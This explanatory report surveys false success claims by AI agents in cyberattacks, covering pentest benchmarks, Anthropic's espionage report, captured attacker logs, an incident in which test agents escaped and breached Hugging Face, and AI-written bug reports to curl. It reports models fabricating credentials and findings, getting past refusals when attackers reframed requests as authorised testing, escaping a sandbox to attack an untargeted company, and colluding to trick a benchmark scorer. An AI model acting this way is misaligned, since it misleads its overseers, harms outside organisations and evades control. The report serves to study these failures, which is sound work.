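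ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, and the researchers scored the first ten. It could run that long because it split the work into sessions, summarising its progress and clearing its context window between them. With GPT-5 it scored 53.2 points, compared with 38.6 for the same model in Codex. The extra hours may not be the main reason for the higher score, since ARTEMIS also ran several agents in parallel and wrote special instructions for each task. CyAgent with GPT-5 also ran longer than Codex but scored only 19.4.

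Three other harnesses produced no findings. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo got stuck in early scanning because it followed a rigid order of tasks. ARTEMIS used the same models as Claude Code and MAPTA but had no refusals.

These results come from one network and from models released by 2025. A researcher watched the agents at all times, and the university's IT staff knew about the test. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how often current agents report false findings, but they show that an agent can score competitively with professionals while sending its client many more of them.

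### What attackers got from their agents

Attackers need accurate findings too, since a false password wastes their time. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes GTG-1002, a group that Anthropic believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that the group was using Claude Code against about 30 organisations, and confirmed a handful of intrusions. It estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to attack.

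Anthropic found that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. The operators had to check every result Claude claimed, and Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The false credentials are the more surprising failure, because Claude could check credentials by trying to log in, and was already doing so with stolen ones on the targets' systems. Anthropic does not say whether Claude skipped the check in these cases or misread the result.

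It is also unclear how carefully the operators validated the results. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding a flaw and preparing an exploit, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, a person spent 5 to 20 minutes on the results of 2 to 6 hours of work in a database. That is enough time to read a summary but not to retrace the work. The group's software did have one outside check, which tested whether an exploit made the target contact a separate server.

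Anthropic gives no rate of false claims, so "frequently" could mean a tenth of Claude's claims or most of them. Anthropic also doesn't explain why most of the attacks failed. The targets' defences may have held, Claude may have given up, or the operators may have acted on false information.

Outside researchers doubted other parts of the account. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, asked why attackers would get such good results from models that obstruct and hallucinate for everyone else. Independent researcher Kevin Beaumont said the attackers had invented nothing new. The article also noted that few attacks succeeded and that Anthropic had not detailed the techniques.

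These objections concern how capable and independent the agent was. They don't contradict Anthropic's admission that the agent made false claims, and Tentler's experience with unreliable models fits that admission well. But the admission also lacks detail, so outsiders can't check which claims were false or how Anthropic knew. Anthropic suggests that other companies' models probably behave the same way, although it could observe only Claude.

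Attackers have continued to find agents useful, even if false claims slowed GTG-1002 down. A September threat report by Anthropic (2026) describes a hacktivist, several criminals and a state spy who each kept up attacks on multiple victims. A year earlier, such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators.

### A thousand captured sessions

OALABS, a malware-analysis group, obtained much fuller records of another attacker. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes how the attacker installed Claude Code and Codex on a hacked server and used them to attack other companies. The server's owner noticed and copied the files, which included more than 1,000 agent sessions with the attacker's prompts, the tools used and the models' reasoning. The files also held other evidence that the attacker had breached at least 14 companies.

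Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that the attacker often gave Claude only vague instructions, and that Claude looked for vulnerabilities, wrote the exploits and validated the access itself. The agent therefore often judged its own success, and the attacker may not have been able to spot its mistakes.

Claude's claims to have entered a company's systems can be checked against logs and stolen files, but its financial estimates are harder to check. For each successful breach, Claude wrote a report estimating how much money the data could bring in, and one report, titled "Goldmine", ranked the victims by likely ransom. As Help Net Security notes, nothing in the logs confirms that the attacker made any money, so there is no outcome to compare with the estimates, which may be reasonable or just guesses.

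A useful success rate would require the number of companies attacked. Dividing the 14 breaches by the 1,000 sessions gives 1.4%, but one breach can take many sessions, and other sessions may have been spent writing tools. The files also contain website design sessions from the software developer whose Claude installation the attacker stole, so anyone counting claims would first have to separate the two users' sessions.

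Refusals probably explain few of the attacker's failures. OALABS found nine recorded policy violations for Claude Opus 4.5 and one for GPT-5.2-Codex. The attacker described the work as an authorised security test and softened the wording when a model objected.

Researchers could use such logs to measure false claims of success in real attacks. Whenever an agent claimed to have gained access, they could check whether the next command that relied on that access worked.

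Even a complete count would cover only attackers who left their logs behind. Cisco Talos, a security research group that has collected many attackers' prompt logs, also attributes its access to these logs to attackers' mistakes. Attackers who are careless with their files may well be careless about checking an agent's work.

Detection can bias the published cases in a similar way. Suppose 50 attack campaigns use careless agents and 50 use careful ones. If defenders notice 40% of the careless campaigns but only 10% of the careful ones, they will see 20 careless campaigns and 5 careful ones. Careless agents would then account for 80% of published cases, even though only 50% of the campaigns used them.

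### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was running *ExploitGym* on GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, with their usual refusals reduced. The agents escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to attack it. They spent about four days inside its systems.

The *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lists repeated actions and hallucinated text in the logs among the signs that the attacker was an AI. According to a Cloud Security Alliance press release (2026), the post-mortem draws on a first-hand account from Hugging Face's response team and public disclosures by both companies.

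The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* reports that most of these agents' 17,600 actions failed, but the agents kept trying until enough actions worked. This is strong evidence that agents can persist on a real target, but no evidence that they usually do, since an agent that quit early would have left little or no trace at Hugging Face.

According to iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise*, the agents wasted some effort repeating actions that had already succeeded, most likely because parallel copies lost track of what the others had done. This is the opposite of claiming a false success, because the agent treats a completed step as unfinished. Benkraouda and colleagues measured a different kind of repetition, in which agents reran commands without solving the challenge. A shared record of completed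 steps might prevent the duplicated work, but it wouldn't help an agent that has run out of ideas.

The post-mortem also concluded that the agents missed their goal. According to iTnews, they were looking for the answers to *ExploitGym* but took partial answers to CyberGym instead. If so, this was a serious failure to check a result, because the agents could have read the files to see which benchmark they were for.

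Other accounts make that conclusion less certain. Hugging Face's own timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), links the five datasets that the agents accessed to "ExploitGym/CyberGym" without specifying which. The evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood examined the agents' activity from June 26 to July 13. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports their finding that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked. An agent with that aim might have found material from a related benchmark useful.

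METR and Redwood found that much of the discussion on the agents' message board was about "impossible" challenges and how to pass them by tricking the scorer. The attacks on the test harness in Koyalwar's audit were similar but smaller in scale. A score obtained this way, like a guessed flag, is not evidence that the agent solved the challenge. METR and Redwood used about $400,000 of model credits from OpenAI, which suggests that models did much of the reading. Their account of the agents' motives may therefore contain some of the errors that LLM judges usually make.

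The agents' invented text caused problems even though it wasn't addressed to anyone. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote the post-mortem, writes for the training organisation SANS that responders had to work through more than 17,000 events mixed with the agents' monologues. The agents had also scattered benchmark code that looked like rootkits, programs that hide an intruder. Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure, partly because its staff couldn't tell this code from real rootkits.

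Lee expects the post-mortem to change as its authors learn more. According to iTnews, they also acknowledge that future attacks may look different as models and harnesses improve, or when experienced people direct the agents. Clumsy repetition is a useful clue in this intrusion, but defenders shouldn't assume that a tidy attack is the work of a person.

### Bug reports from strangers

Software maintainers receive false findings from strangers. The curl project, which maintains a free data-transfer program with perhaps 30 billion installations, used to pay people who reported real vulnerabilities. It ended this bug bounty in January 2026 after receiving what LWN, a news site for open-source developers, describes as too much "slop", or worthless AI-written reports.

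The curl project blames bounties for giving people too strong an incentive to make up problems, according to a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. The size of the payments could explain this. In an opinion piece for the bounty platform Bugcrowd, a hacker called AMR puts the total at $86,000 for 78 confirmed vulnerabilities, or about $1,100 each. Stenberg gave The Stack slightly higher figures of about 87 vulnerabilities and over $100,000, which is nearly the same average.

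Suppose a model can write a plausible report in a few minutes, and the report has a 2% chance of being right. At $1,100 per confirmed flaw, the submitter can expect to earn $22 per report. The maintainers receive 49 invalid reports for every valid one, and if each takes an hour to check, they spend 49 hours on the invalid ones. A bounty that pays for correct reports and doesn't penalise wrong ones rewards guessing, as does the exam scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticise, but here the maintainers lose time checking the guesses.

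Stenberg tried several ways to discourage such reports. He told LWN that he had added a form asking whether the reporter had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banning offenders did little because they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough.

The failed form also shows why these reports are weak evidence about coding agents. Maintainers can't tell whether an agent ran the software and misread the result, a chatbot invented the flaw without running anything, or a person exaggerated a model's cautious answer. Stenberg thinks the problem is people more than AI, and AMR blames hackers who have become lazy. A person could have tested the claim before sending it, regardless of who or what wrote the text.

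Invalid reports also don't show how often AI helps find real flaws. *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, a blog post that collects news about the decision, notes that nobody can determine the exact share of AI-written reports that are nonsense. Stenberg knows of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to fixes. Maintainers never see the runs in which an agent found nothing and said so, or stopped before looking properly, so the reports they receive can't show how often agents give up.

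The reports to curl seem to have improved during 2026. Stenberg writes on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that he has gone from complaining about slop to seeing "high quality chaos", a change he dates to around March. This is one maintainer's impression of one project, but he has read its reports for years and was a prominent critic of the bad ones.

Better models are a plausible cause, but curl had ended its bounty only weeks earlier. People who invented flaws in the hope of payment then had less reason to send reports, so the average report might have improved even if the models had not. If reports to similar projects that kept their bounties also improved over the same months, better models would be the more likely cause.
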